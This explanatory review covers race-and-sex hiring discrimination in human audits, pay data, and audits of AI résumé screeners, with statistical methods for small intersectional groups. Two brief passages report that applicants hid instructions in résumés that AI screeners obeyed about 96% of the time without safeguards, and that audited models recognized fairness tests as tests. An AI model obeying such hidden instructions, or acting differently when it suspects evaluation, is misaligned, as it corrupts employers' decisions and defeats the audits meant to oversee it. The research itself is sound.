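A newer audit found that employers called back Black men less often than Black women. For *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) sent 36,880 applications from fictitious new graduates to 9,220 job advertisements in 2016 and 2017. Employers called back about 15% of white men. The rate was 2.1 percentage points lower for Black men and 1.4 points lower for Black women.

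The choice of names may explain part of the difference between Black men and Black women. The Black women were named Kiara Banks and Jasmin Booker, and people are less likely to recognize Kiara and Jasmin as Black names than Darius, one of the men's names. The researchers think the surnames make up for this. If the surnames don't, some employers took these applicants for white, and the true penalty for Black women is larger than 1.4 points.

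### How the pattern changes with the job

Braun and colleagues found the largest gaps in management jobs, where Black men got 28% fewer callbacks than white men and white women got 18% fewer. Black women got between 18% and 28% fewer, a serious disadvantage but much smaller than the 41% expected if the two penalties multiplied.

The researchers think gaps are larger where employers rely on judgment instead of checkable qualifications. In jobs with more routine work, listing a sales internship, or both programming and data-analysis skills, narrowed the gap with white men by about four points, but the same credentials didn't narrow it in jobs that depend more on judgment. This result combines Black, Hispanic and white women with Black and Hispanic men, so it doesn't show whether credentials help Black women in particular.

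Software engineering has a similar pattern in junior jobs and nearly the opposite one in senior jobs. Weisshaar, Chavez and Hutt (2024), in *Hiring Discrimination Under Pressures to Diversify*, sent over 11,000 applications to employers in 40 metropolitan areas. For junior jobs, according to the Carolina Population Center, white women got 16.8% fewer callbacks than white men, Black women 25.9% fewer, and Black men 33.5% fewer. Black women would have gotten 45% fewer if the separate race and sex penalties multiplied, and 50% fewer if they added. A remedy that corrected for both penalties in full would therefore give Black women about a third more callbacks than white men.

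For senior jobs, employers preferred white women to everyone else and treated Black women about the same as Black and white men. The researchers interviewed more than 60 recruiters and other employees involved in screening, and concluded that companies value women and Black applicants for adding diversity, especially at senior levels, where they are scarce. Chavez suggests that companies can get that benefit from white women, whom they see as less disruptive.

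Park and Oh (2025), in *Getting a Foot in the Door*, found something similar when they combined 37 US audits covering 243,202 applications. The more women there were in an occupation, the more employers favored white women over white men. Black women got no clear advantage over Black men in the same occupations. This difference between the races was statistically significant in a direct test, but the estimates for Black applicants are imprecise. The 37 audits include the two in the table above, so this evidence is not fully independent.

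These audits suggest that results for white women are a poor guide to how employers treat Black women. Where employers penalize white women, such as in management and junior software jobs, Black women seem to avoid much of the sex penalty but still face a race penalty. They often don't share the benefit when employers favor white women.

It is less clear how far this applies outside the United States. *The Racialized and Gendered Workplace* (2020), which reports an experiment in five European countries, describes earlier findings on sex and ethnic discrimination as inconsistent. It cites a 2016 meta-analysis that found no systematic difference in the ethnic discrimination that minority men and minority women faced.

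### Three theories about Black women's position

Social scientists have proposed three main explanations of how race and sex combine. The first, double jeopardy, is that Black women suffer both penalties and perhaps an additional one. The second, intersectional invisibility, is that people picture a typical woman as white and a typical Black person as a man. Black women fit neither picture, so they may escape some of the hostility toward each group but also get less notice and credit. The third is that hostility toward a minority falls mainly on its men, whom the dominant group sees as rivals or threats.

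| Theory | Black women compared with Black men | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Double jeopardy | Worse, if employers penalize women | Zero or negative |
| Intersectional invisibility | Depends on the job | Positive where employers penalize women, negative where they favor them |
| Hostility toward minority men | Better | Positive |

In the best-known experiment supporting double jeopardy, from 2012, the psychologists Ashleigh Rosette and Robert Livingston had people evaluate the leader of a company that had done well or badly. When the company had done badly, participants rated a Black woman more harshly than either a Black man or a white woman. When it had done well, they rated the three about equally, and all below a white man.

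Richardson, Rudman and Glick, in *Double Jeopardy or Greater Latitude*, found the opposite for assertive behavior. They gave participants identical descriptions of a dominant, career-minded person, varying only the person's race and sex. Participants rated the Black woman more likeable and hireable than the white woman or the Black man, and about equal to the white man.

The most direct evidence for invisibility comes from memory tests. In 2010, Amanda Sesko and Monica Biernat showed white students photographs of faces and later asked which ones they had seen. The students were worst at telling which Black women they had seen and which were new. In a second study, participants were more likely to attribute a comment from a group discussion to the wrong person if a Black woman had made it. Such errors could affect promotions, but the studies provide little evidence about how a recruiter judges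 résumés one at a time.

*Can an Agentic Black Woman Get Ahead?* (Livingston, Rosette and Washington, 2012), a more famous experiment on how people react to assertive leaders, suggested that invisibility could also protect Black women. According to The Journalist's Resource, 84 people, none of them Black, saw a profile of a senior vice president at a large company, in one of eight versions that varied the executive's race, sex and management style. White women and Black men lost status when they were dominant instead of supportive, but Black women and white men did not. The British Psychological Society's explanation was that Black women match neither the stereotype of a threatening Black person nor that of a woman challenging men's position. It added that the researchers did not claim that Black women escape prejudice at work.

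The finding has not held up. The original study divided 84 people among eight versions, or about ten people per version, so it could reliably detect only very large differences. FORRT's page on *Can an Agentic Black Woman Get Ahead?* lists a failed replication from 2023. A 2026 replication with 1,996 participants, *Can Agentic Black Women Get Ahead?*, also failed. Black women lost status for being dominant, as did white women and men. This replication was a registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan before researchers collect the data, so a disappointing result is less likely to go unpublished. The 2026 study should count for far more than the original. It also makes the result from Richardson and colleagues look less secure, although they asked about likeability and hiring, not status.

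The junior software jobs are a good test of hostility toward minority men, because Black men did worse there than Black women. Rental housing has a similar pattern. *Missing Results of Discrimination* (Gaddis, Quadlin and colleagues, 2025) combined 52 audits containing nearly 330,000 tests and found that landlords discriminated against Black men relative to white men, treated Black women about the same as white men, and preferred white women.

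The housing result is consistent with landlords being biased against Black women. Suppose landlords reply to 50% of white men, 55% of white women, 45% of Black men and 50% of Black women. Black women do as well as white men only because a five-point advantage for women cancels a five-point penalty for being Black. The race penalty is the same for both sexes, so there is no interaction. To show that landlords target Black men in particular, researchers need to find a larger race gap among men than among women.

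None of these theories explains all the hiring results. Simple double jeopardy does not fit the results for junior software jobs, and hostility toward minority men does not fit those for the 108 large employers, where Black women did slightly worse than Black men. Invisibility fits the widest range of results, but that is partly because it can predict either a positive or a negative interaction. It would be more convincing if researchers used it to predict in advance which jobs would produce which result.

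### What pay and employment show

Black women earn less than white men, white women and Black men, but more than the separate gaps for race and sex would predict. In 2021, median weekly earnings for full-time workers were $1,125 for white men, $925 for white women, $825 for Black men and $776 for Black women, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| Step | Weekly earnings |
| --- | --- |
| White men | $1,125 |
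| Race gap, measured among men | −$300 |
| Sex gap, measured among white workers | −$200 |
| Prediction for Black women | $625 |
| Remainder | +$151 |
| Black women's actual earnings | $776 |

If the gaps multiply instead of adding, the prediction is $678 and the remainder is $98. The remainder is positive because the sex gap was $49 among Black workers and $200 among white workers. The sex gap has been smaller among Black workers for decades.

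The figures do not adjust for education, occupation or experience, and part of the remainder reflects how little Black men earn, so they do not show that employers give Black women a bonus. The median Black woman still earned $349 a week, or 31%, less than the median white man.

The figures also leave out people without jobs. In September 2025, unemployment was 7.5% among Black women aged 20 and over, compared with 4.4% for the whole workforce. If low-paid workers are the most likely to lose their jobs, a group's median pay can rise during layoffs even if nobody gets a raise.

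### Why callbacks and pay can point in different directions

An audit gives applicants equal qualifications, but pay reflects the education and experience people have. A Black woman whom employers kept out of good jobs at 22 may have a weaker résumé at 40. An audit that gives her the same résumé as a white man will not count that loss as discrimination, though the loss will still affect her pay.

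Galos and Coppock (2023), in *Gender Composition Predicts Gender Bias*, reviewed more than 70 audits from over 26 countries and also found that employers' preference for women rises with the share of women in an occupation. Male-dominated occupations pay relatively well. Suppose employers call back 20% of women and 10% of men for a job paying $800 a week, and the reverse for a job paying $1,600. Men and women who apply equally to both jobs will have the same 15% callback rate. But if callbacks lead to jobs at the same rate, the women hired will earn $1,067 a week on average and the men $1,333.

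A callback is also only the first step toward a job, and Bertrand and Mullainathan warned that they could not convert their results into gaps in hiring or pay. Callback gaps can overstate the harm, because some missed interviews would not have led to an offer, or understate it, because employers may discriminate again at the interview. Braun and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found larger gaps in job offers than in callbacks. Audits also exclude jobs that people find through friends and relatives.

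### What evidence would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be a larger audit designed to measure the interaction. At the 24% contact rate of the 108 large employers, researchers would need about 117,000 applications to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 1.4 percentage points. If the interaction is positive in some types of job and negative in others, they would need roughly that many applications for each type. They would also have to send applications from all four groups to the same jobs, which the Boston and Chicago audit did not do, and check beforehand that employers recognize Black women's names as easily as Black men's.

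Comparing different kinds of jobs could help distinguish the theories. If Black women do better than the separate effects of race and sex predict in jobs where employers penalize white women, and worse in jobs where employers favor white women, that would support invisibility. Doing worse than predicted in both kinds of job would support the stronger form of double jeopardy. Doing better than predicted in both would suggest that employers direct their hostility mainly at Black men.

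An audit can't track invented applicants into jobs, so researchers would also need employers' records of real applicants, including who got interviews, offers and promotions, and what they were paid. Those records would show whether a small gap in callbacks grows at later stages. To tell how much of any growth is due to discrimination, researchers would still need to compare applicants with similar qualifications or run experiments on interviews and pay decisions.

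## What tests of AI systems show about race and sex together

The best-known test of AI systems by skin color and sex together is *Gender Shades*, which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in 2018. They tested software that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold for labeling faces in photographs as male or female. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, rated each person's skin on a scale that dermatologists use, and counted the wrong labels for each combination of skin type and sex. In August 2018, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The table gives the error rates for two of the companies.

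| Group | Microsoft, 2017 | Microsoft, 2018 | IBM, 2017 | IBM, 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0% | 0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 0.3% | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.3% | 12.0% | 0.6% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 1.5% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

Separate audits by sex and skin type would have shown that Microsoft's software had a problem, but not how concentrated the errors were. In 2017 it was wrong for 10.7% of women and 2.6% of men, and for 12.9% of darker-skinned people and 0.7% of lighter-skinned people. Darker-skinned women were in 21% of the photographs but accounted for about 70% of the errors. The error rate for them was 20.8%, and it would have been 7.7% if the effects of skin type and sex had just added together. The Face++ software was wrong for 34.5% of darker-skinned women but for less than 1% of men of either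 skin type.

By the retest, Face++ had cut its error rate for darker-skinned women to 4.1%. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named, did much worse, at 31.4% and 22.5%. The publicity probably helped, since the named companies improved while these two still had the same problem a year later. IBM's software now worked well for both darker-skinned men and lighter-skinned women, so its remaining errors were almost entirely tied to the combination of darker skin and being female.

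These results are old, and the software has since changed. They also concern a task with a right answer, whereas nobody knows the right score for a résumé. Researchers who test AI hiring tools therefore usually run a correspondence audit, with a model in place of the employer.

### An early audit in which Black men did worst

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a program can measure how similar two texts are. They used 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations and put a name at the top of each résumé. There were 20 first names for each of the four groups, all with the surname Williams. For each job, they selected the 10% of résumés most similar to the description and checked whether the groups were equally represented.

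Each comparison had 27 tests, one for each combination of three models and nine occupations. White names did significantly better than Black names in about 85% of the tests. Male names did better than female names in 14 tests and worse in 3. The next table shows how many tests favored each group when the researchers compared race and sex together.

| Comparison | First group favored | Second group favored | No significant difference |
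| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White men and white women | 5 | 7 | 15 |
| White women and Black women | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Black women and Black men | 18 | 4 | 5 |
| White men and Black men | 27 | 0 | 0 |

Women won more tests than men among white names, and far more among Black names, even though the result by sex alone suggests that these models disadvantage women. The results can differ because each test takes the top tenth of a different pool, and because the table shows the number of wins but not their size. The result by race describes the disadvantage of Black men well, but it exaggerates that of Black women, who trailed white women in about half the tests. Wilson and Caliskan did not compare Black women with white men.

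The racial result also depends on how common the names are. The white names in the main test appeared about five and a half times as often in a large body of online text as the Black names, roughly in line with the two groups' shares of the US population. When the researchers used white names that were as rare as the Black ones, the systems favored Black names in 14 of the 27 tests and white names in only 6. Real white applicants tend to have more common names, so the first result may be closer to what would happen in practice, but it looks more like a penalty for unusual names than for being Black. Name frequency can't explain the gap between Black women and Black men, because the researchers chose equally common names for those two groups.

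### What two separate audits would miss

In a much larger experiment, *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés for 20 entry-level jobs on a scale from 0 to 100. They drew each applicant's education, experience and skills at random from real-world data, then assigned a name at random. The published score differences below adjust for what was on the résumés.

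| Comparison | Difference in score |
| --- | --- |
| Women compared with men | +0.452 |
| Black compared with white applicants | −0.074 |
| Black women compared with white men | +0.379 |
| White women compared with white men | +0.223 |
| Black men compared with white men | −0.303 |

An auditor who tested race alone would find a gap of 0.074 points, which is not significant at the usual 5% level, and would probably pass the model. The gap is small because two larger gaps partly cancel: Black men scored 0.303 points below white men, while Black women scored 0.156 above white women. White women scored 0.223 above white men, so adding the separate effects of race and sex would put Black women 0.08 below white men (0.223 − 0.303). Black women actually scored about 0.38 above white men, an interaction of about +0.46 in their favor. An audit by sex alone would find that the model favors women, but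 neither audit would show that Black men scored lowest.

The two single-axis figures, for race and for sex, add up to +0.378, almost exactly the published gap between Black women and white men. When the four groups are the same size, the sum must equal that gap, because white women and Black men each count once in favor and once against, and so cancel out. Adding the figures doesn't work when the groups differ in size, as they do in most real applicant pools. In the first hiring table, both single-axis gaps are zero, but the firm hires 18% of white men and no Black women.

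The differences in this experiment are small. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants would get through. Black women's chances would be 1.7 percentage points higher than white men's, and Black men's 1.4 points lower. These gaps would satisfy the four-fifths rule even if an auditor compared all four groups.

VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), the researchers' summary of the published study, adds results for four more models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b. All five models gave women higher scores than men, and most gave Black men lower scores than white men.

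### Newer models and the gap in favor of Black applicants

The widest comparison of models so far suggests that the old racial gap has disappeared or reversed. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen models released between 2023 and 2026. Each model acted as a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether an applicant should get a phone interview. The researchers created four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real job postings, or 24,024 pairs per model. The two applicants in a pair differed only in whether they had a Black-sounding or white-sounding name.

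Only the oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, favored white applicants, by 2.1 percentage points. Of the thirteen later models, nine favored Black applicants by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four had no significant gap. Two of the nine results are weak enough that they could be due to chance, given how many models the researchers tested.

They ran a second test on thirteen of the models, comparing men with women. It used all four combinations of race and sex, but the paper reports only the overall gap between men and women, so it has no separate figure for Black women. The last column below estimates how Black women did compared with white men by adding the two published gaps, using the shortcut from the previous table. The estimate assumes that the race test included about as many women as men, and it is rough because the two tests were run separately.

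| Model and release date | Black minus white (points) | Women minus men (points) | Estimated gap, Black women minus white men (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, May 2023 | −2.1 | −1.9 | −4.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | +0.4 | +5.8 | +6.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, August 2025 | +1.0 | +2.1 | +3.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, February 2026 | +1.0 | +0.6 | +1.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, March 2026 | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
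| GLM-5.1, April 2026 | +1.6 | +0.7 | +2.3 |

Black women therefore seem to have done at least as well as white men with these later models. Most of the gaps were small, but Claude 3 Haiku accepted only about 25% of applicants and favored women enough that men's acceptance rate failed the four-fifths rule.

The published figures don't show whether Black women did as well as white women or Black men. GLM-5.1, for example, favored Black applicants by 1.6 points on average. That average could result from favoring Black men over white men by 3.2 points and treating Black and white women alike. The researchers already have the data to find out. Judging from the margins of error on their results by sex, they could measure the interaction between race and sex to within about 0.3 to 0.7 points for each model.

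Gao and colleagues think the reversal comes from changes in the later stages of training, when developers teach a model how to respond to users. That is plausible, but their evidence for the old pattern comes from a single model.

In a later audit, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found even less difference by race or sex. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to assess applications for jobs, loans and urgent medical care. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, or ranked four at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons by race or sex was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. In hiring, the models shortlisted about 56% of applicants, and the rates for applicants with Black names and those with white names differed by 0.2 percentage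 points.

This result is strong because the researchers also checked how small a gap their method could detect. When they planted artificial gaps in the medical rankings, they detected the larger ones but could not reliably detect the smallest. In hiring, they could rule out a penalty for Black names larger than about a twentieth of a place in a ranking of four.

Their names covered every combination of race and sex, but they too reported results only for race and sex separately. If the race gap and the sex gap are both near zero, Black women must have done about as well as white men. Both of these groups could still have done worse than Black men and white women, as in the first hiring table.

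### Two audits that tested the combination directly

*Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) tested free chatbots as a busy manager might use them. It covered 13 versions of eight companies' products and used three résumés: a strong one for a finance job, a moderate one for human resources, and a weak one for a senior job in fraud prevention. Each résumé was given 18 names that signaled Black, Hispanic and white men and women. Each chatbot scored each résumé from 1 to 100, three times per name, and also scored it with the name removed.

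The results are mixed. The fast version of Google's Gemini scored the weak résumé 21 points lower with a Black woman's name than with no name, and 8 points lower with a white woman's name. The drop was 19 points for a Black man's name and 21 for a white man's. Having a Black name rather than a white one therefore lowered women's scores by 12.5 points but did not lower men's, which is the kind of interaction between race and sex that hurts Black women. For the human resources résumé, however, the same chatbot took off 15 points for white men and about 5 or 6 for each of the other three groups.

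Each of these figures rests on only three first names. With 39 combinations of chatbot and job, about two would show a significant interaction by chance. Averaged over all 39, Black women scored 1.2 points higher than white men, 0.6 higher than Black men and 0.1 lower than white women. These averages don't suggest a general penalty for Black women, though a manager who uses one chatbot for one job may get a different result.

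Webster also tested whether the chatbots could judge résumés by giving them some for the wrong job. For the human resources job, the fast version of ChatGPT scored the right résumé 83 and the other two 61 and 24. Grok scored them 92, 92 and 89. In the bias test, Grok had also given every name the same score on two of the three résumés. It looked fair because it gave nearly every résumé a high score. An audit that reports no bias should therefore also report whether the system can tell a good applicant from a bad one.

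*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) tested six small, free-to-download models by having them play job seekers of a stated race and sex. The models rated their interest in a job from 1 to 10. Half of the advertisements used inclusive language, and the others used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit", which can suggest that outsiders are unwelcome. For the advertisements with such phrases, the average rating was 6.80 for Black women and 6.78 for Black men. The researchers found no interaction between race and sex for either type of advertisement.

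This result is very weak evidence about screening, because the model was playing a Black woman reading an advertisement, not judging a Black woman's application. The researchers also suggest that their wording was so strongly associated with race that sex could have little effect.

The researchers had the models act as recruiters, but varied race and sex separately in those tests. With inclusive advertisements, Black candidates scored 8.45 and white candidates 7.16. With exclusionary advertisements, the scores were 6.25 and 6.16. On average, then, the exclusionary wording removed an advantage for Black candidates, leaving them about level with white candidates. The researchers call this a penalty for nonwhite candidates because their scores fell further. One model, Mistral, however, scored nonwhite candidates below white ones.

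### Why the results conflict

The age of the model explains some of the disagreement, but different audits of the same model also conflict. An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favored women and scored Black women highest. Gao and colleagues found that it favored men, and their figures imply that Black women did about four points worse than white men. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two other studies that both used the same version of GPT-3.5 to screen résumés. One found extensive racial and gender bias, and the other found none.

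One reason is that researchers ask models for different kinds of answers. GPT-3.5 approved 91% of applicants in the yes-or-no test, so only the weakest were at risk of rejection, whereas a score from 0 to 100 can also show differences among strong applicants. Results also depend on which outcome is measured. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) found that a group of older models were more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé, but most of them recommended lower pay for women, a disadvantage that an audit of hiring decisions alone would have missed.

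The order in which applications are listed can also affect how a model ranks them. In the tests by Vohra and Ravikiran, being listed first raised an application's rank by about a tenth of a place, at least as much as any effect of race or sex they measured. When the four applications were identical except for the names, the models always ranked them as tied. When asked afterward what the request was for, the models usually answered that it was a test of fairness. They also gave ties when only a hobby differed, so the ties don't prove that a preference was hidden. But an audit with obviously matched résumés may reveal nothing about how a model ranks real applicants, whose résumés differ.

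Test results also depend on how an application signals race and sex. A name also suggests age and social class, and a rare name may count against an applicant simply because it is rare. An explicit label removes that ambiguity but is much harder to ignore, especially when the application contains little other information. Kitahara and Yamaguchi's recruiter tests gave the models no information about the candidates' qualifications, which probably made race seem more important than it would on a full résumé.

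Realistic details in a hiring prompt can create race and sex gaps that a simpler test doesn't find. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) added details such as the company's name, a description of its culture, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced differences of up to 12% in interview rates. The gaps always favored Black over white applicants and women over men. Telling the models to avoid bias, which had worked in simpler tests, no longer solved the problem. Changing the models' internal calculations worked better, keeping the gaps below 2.5%.

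Both the chatbot audit and the yes-or-no audit tested Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the chatbot audit, where it was the fast version of Gemini, white men did badly in one job and white women did relatively well in another. In the yes-or-no audit, it had almost no gap by sex and a gap of only 0.4 points by race. Chance may explain part of the difference, because the chatbot audit used only a few names and the yes-or-no audit used thousands of pairs. The audits also used different prompts, and it would be unwise to treat either result as a fixed property of the model.

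Most of these audits also stop before anyone makes a hiring decision. Recruiters who review a model's recommendations may not correct its biases. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe a 2025 experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with the help of a simulated AI that preferred some races. Even when the bias was moderate, the participants followed the AI's recommendations up to 90% of the time.

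A hiring process can slightly disadvantage Black women even when its AI model slightly favors them, because a recruiter who doesn't defer to the model may add a bias of their own. Suppose a model advances 35% of white men and 36.7% of Black women, the gap that the GPT-3.5 experiment found. If recruiters then call back 24.7% of those white men and 22.7% of those Black women, the rates in the audit of 108 large employers, 8.6% of all white male applicants and 8.3% of all Black female applicants will get a call.

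### What would settle the question for systems in use

The laboratory audits provide little evidence that recent language models generally impose a distinct penalty on Black women. But employers don't use a model on its own. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) argue that an audit should cover the whole system as an employer has configured it, including the prompt, the screening rules and who can override them. They tested four models with 210 résumés and six ways of asking for a judgment, and found little or no bias from names. Other results depended heavily on the setup. Safeguards cut the success rate of instructions that applicants had hidden in résumés from about 96% to less than 6%.

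Evidence on systems in use is scarce, and most of it treats race and sex separately. Webster describes a study of about 400,000 candidates whom a commercial platform had assessed for 26 employers. The impact ratio was 0.93 for Black compared with white candidates and 0.98 for women compared with men. Both are good, though the researchers were affiliated with the platform. Multiplying the ratios would put Black women's rate at about 91% of white men's, but this shortcut for equal groups doesn't work for real candidates, so the true figure could be much better or worse. The analysis of 4 million applications to pymetrics covered only race.

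As with human employers, the first step would be to record how many applicants from each of the four groups pass each stage, including cases where a recruiter overruled the system. New York City already requires part of this.

An auditor could isolate the system's response to race and sex by making four versions of each real application, one for each combination of race and sex, changing only the names. The auditor would then run them all through the employer's system with its actual job descriptions and cutoffs. This is much easier than auditing human employers, who might notice four copies of one résumé. The auditor would need to use several names for each group, report the interaction between race and sex as well as the averages, and check that the system prefers qualified applicants. The employer would have to repeat the test after each major change, because a new model or prompt can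 reverse the result.

Neither step would measure how the AI's recommendations affect recruiters' decisions. To measure that, the employer could randomly choose which applications recruiters see with a recommendation and which without, then compare Black women's interview and job offer rates in the two groups.

A lawsuit may produce some of these records sooner than voluntary research does. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, whose screening software most large US companies use, must face class-action claims of bias against Black applicants, women and older workers. The claims list these groups separately, so even a full set of impact ratios for them could lack one for Black women.

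## Can small groups be measured, and where should division stop?

Even complete records may include too few Black women to support strong conclusions. In the second hiring table, the firm hired 4 of 50 Black women, or 8%. If those 50 fairly represent the firm's hiring of Black women, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 3% to 19%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time. This one uses the Wilson method, which is more reliable for small counts than the usual textbook formula.

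The firm hired 22% of white men, so it very probably hires Black women at a lower rate. But the true gap could be anywhere from about 3 to 20 percentage points, and the impact ratio from 0.14 to 0.94. The evidence of a gap is therefore stronger than the evidence that the firm fails the four-fifths rule.

The result is also fragile. If the firm had hired six Black women instead of four, the gap would no longer be statistically significant, although the impact ratio would still be only 0.55. Moore's court case had a similar problem, because two promotions would have closed the gap she complained of.

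### How quickly groups shrink

Suppose 20 of the 50 Black women are over 40, and 2 of those 20 have a disability. The table shows how much an auditor could conclude about each group if the firm hired none of its members.

| Group | Applicants | Chance of no hires if the true rate is 20% | Top of the 95% interval after no hires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black women | 50 | 0.001% | 7% |
| Black women over 40 | 20 | 1.2% | 16% |
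| Disabled Black women over 40 | 2 | 64% | 66% |

If only two applicants are disabled women, an auditor can learn almost nothing from the rejection of both. If the auditor also divides the applicants by religion, many groups will have no members.

Each added attribute multiplies the number of groups. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) estimate that a European audit might need 2,592 groups to cover three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, without counting age. An average of 50 people per group would require 129,600 people, and many groups would still have far fewer than 50.

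Testing so many groups also produces false alarms. At the usual 5% level, 2,592 tests would flag about 130 groups even if the algorithm treated everyone alike. Auditors can correct for this, but the correction makes real gaps harder to detect. It probably hid some in the pymetrics data, where Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact against Black applicants in 17.6% of positions before the correction and 10.6% after it. For Hispanic applicants, the share fell from 6.1% to 0.8%.

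### Meaningless numbers or a lower standard

Himmelreich and colleagues describe a dilemma. An auditor who takes every small group's rate at face value will get meaningless numbers, since a group of one person always has a rate of 0% or 100%. Relaxing the standard for small groups avoids this problem but gives the weakest protection to people who may need it most.

They propose three conditions for a good measure. The first, minimal justice, is that the standard should not be lower for disadvantaged groups. Subgroup fairness can violate this because it weights gaps by group size. With a limit of 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the data has no protection, since even a gap of 100 percentage points would pass.

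The second condition is that a measure should apply one idea of fairness consistently. A measure based on equality, for example, must count severe inequality even when it affects few people.

The third concerns incentives. A measure should not reward a developer for knowingly making wrong predictions or for avoiding data. Suppose a model is right for 85% of people overall but only 15% of a small group. If the group is 1% of the data, its score under subgroup fairness is 0.007. If the developer collects data on more members and the group becomes 2% of the data, the score rises to about 0.014. With a limit of 0.01, the added data makes the same model fail a test it had passed.

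Himmelreich and colleagues suggest replacing equality with a minimum level that the model must reach for every group. Their optimist's test presumes that the model meets the minimum unless the data show otherwise, and their pessimist's test presumes that it doesn't. Both use a range of 1.64 standard errors on either side of the group's observed rate.

For the 50 Black women, that range is 1.7% to 14.3%. The firm fails both tests if the minimum hiring rate is 16%, but if the minimum is 10%, it passes the optimist's test and fails the pessimist's. The choice of test therefore decides who is disadvantaged when there is little data. I would be wary of using the optimist's test for hiring, because an employer with few Black applicants will usually pass it.

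When the researchers trained models on growing shares of 18 public datasets, scores from the two tests tended to rise, which suggests that neither test discourages data collection in practice. In a separate experiment, the size-weighted measure did seem to discourage it. But the models in these experiments also learned from the extra data, and better models get better scores. An employer that collects more data only for an audit doesn't get this benefit. If its true hiring rate for Black women is 8%, more data will eventually lower the optimist's figure from 14.3% to 8%.

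The formula is also unreliable for the smallest groups. If a firm rejects both members of a group of two, the standard error is zero, so both tests are calculated as if the true rate were known to be exactly 0%. Himmelreich and colleagues present their tests as illustrations, and very small groups need a different method.

### Three remedies applied to the same firm

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, choose the method according to the amount of data. For the second firm, their test works like this:

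1. The auditor counts the Black women whom the firm hired (4) and rejected (46), and everyone else whom it hired (201) and rejected (749).
2. If all four counts were at least 30, the auditor would use a standard large-sample test. One of them is only 4, so the auditor uses a Bayesian test, which starts with an assumption about the hiring rates and updates it with the data.
3. The starting assumption is that every hiring rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. This has the same effect as adding one imaginary person to each count.
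4. A computer draws many pairs of plausible hiring rates from the updated estimates and calculates the gap for each pair. If the middle 95% of the gaps excludes zero, the auditor reports a disparity.

The updated estimate is 9.6% for Black women and 21.2% for everyone else. The middle 95% of the gaps fall between about 2 and 19 percentage points, so the auditor would report a disparity.

The method also shows when a group is too small to test. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if an algorithm rejects 90% of people overall, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, before the test can find that it is disadvantaged. At the firm's rejection rate of about 80%, the minimum is 16. The two disabled women are therefore far too few, and the 20 Black women over 40 are enough only if the firm hires none of them.

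In experiments on the COMPAS and Adult data, a fixed limit of 10 percentage points flagged some small groups whose gaps could easily have been chance. It also missed a smaller but statistically significant gap in a large group. Statistical significance alone is a poor standard too, because even a gap of half a percentage point can be significant in a group of 100,000 people. An auditor should report both the size of the gap and whether it is significant.

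Another remedy is to borrow information from related groups. If race and sex don't interact, the second firm's hiring rates for the other three groups predict a rate of just under 19% for Black women. An auditor could give that prediction the same weight as 50 real applicants. The estimate for Black women would then be about 13%, halfway between the prediction and the firm's actual rate of 8%.

Borrowing from the other groups' results makes the estimate steadier, but it assumes part of the answer. Counting Black women separately is meant to show whether they do worse than those results predict, and borrowing pulls the estimate toward the prediction. With 5 Black applicants and no hires, the estimate would be 17%, almost entirely because of the assumption.

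Combining several years of records for the same kind of job is safer. If the firm hired 20 of 250 Black women over five years, the rate would still be 8%, but the 95% interval would narrow to 5% to 12%. However, the firm may have changed its practices during those years.

The third remedy is to estimate the combined gap from the separate gaps by race and sex. The totals alone are little help, since the second firm could have hired anywhere from 0 to 35 Black women and still had the same totals.

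Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, show when the separate race and sex gaps are enough to calculate the gap for Black women. A group's impact ratio is its hiring rate relative to the average, which equals its share of hires divided by its share of applicants. If race and sex are unrelated among both applicants and hires, Black women's share of each pool is women's share times Black people's share. Black women's impact ratio is then the ratio for women times the ratio for Black people.

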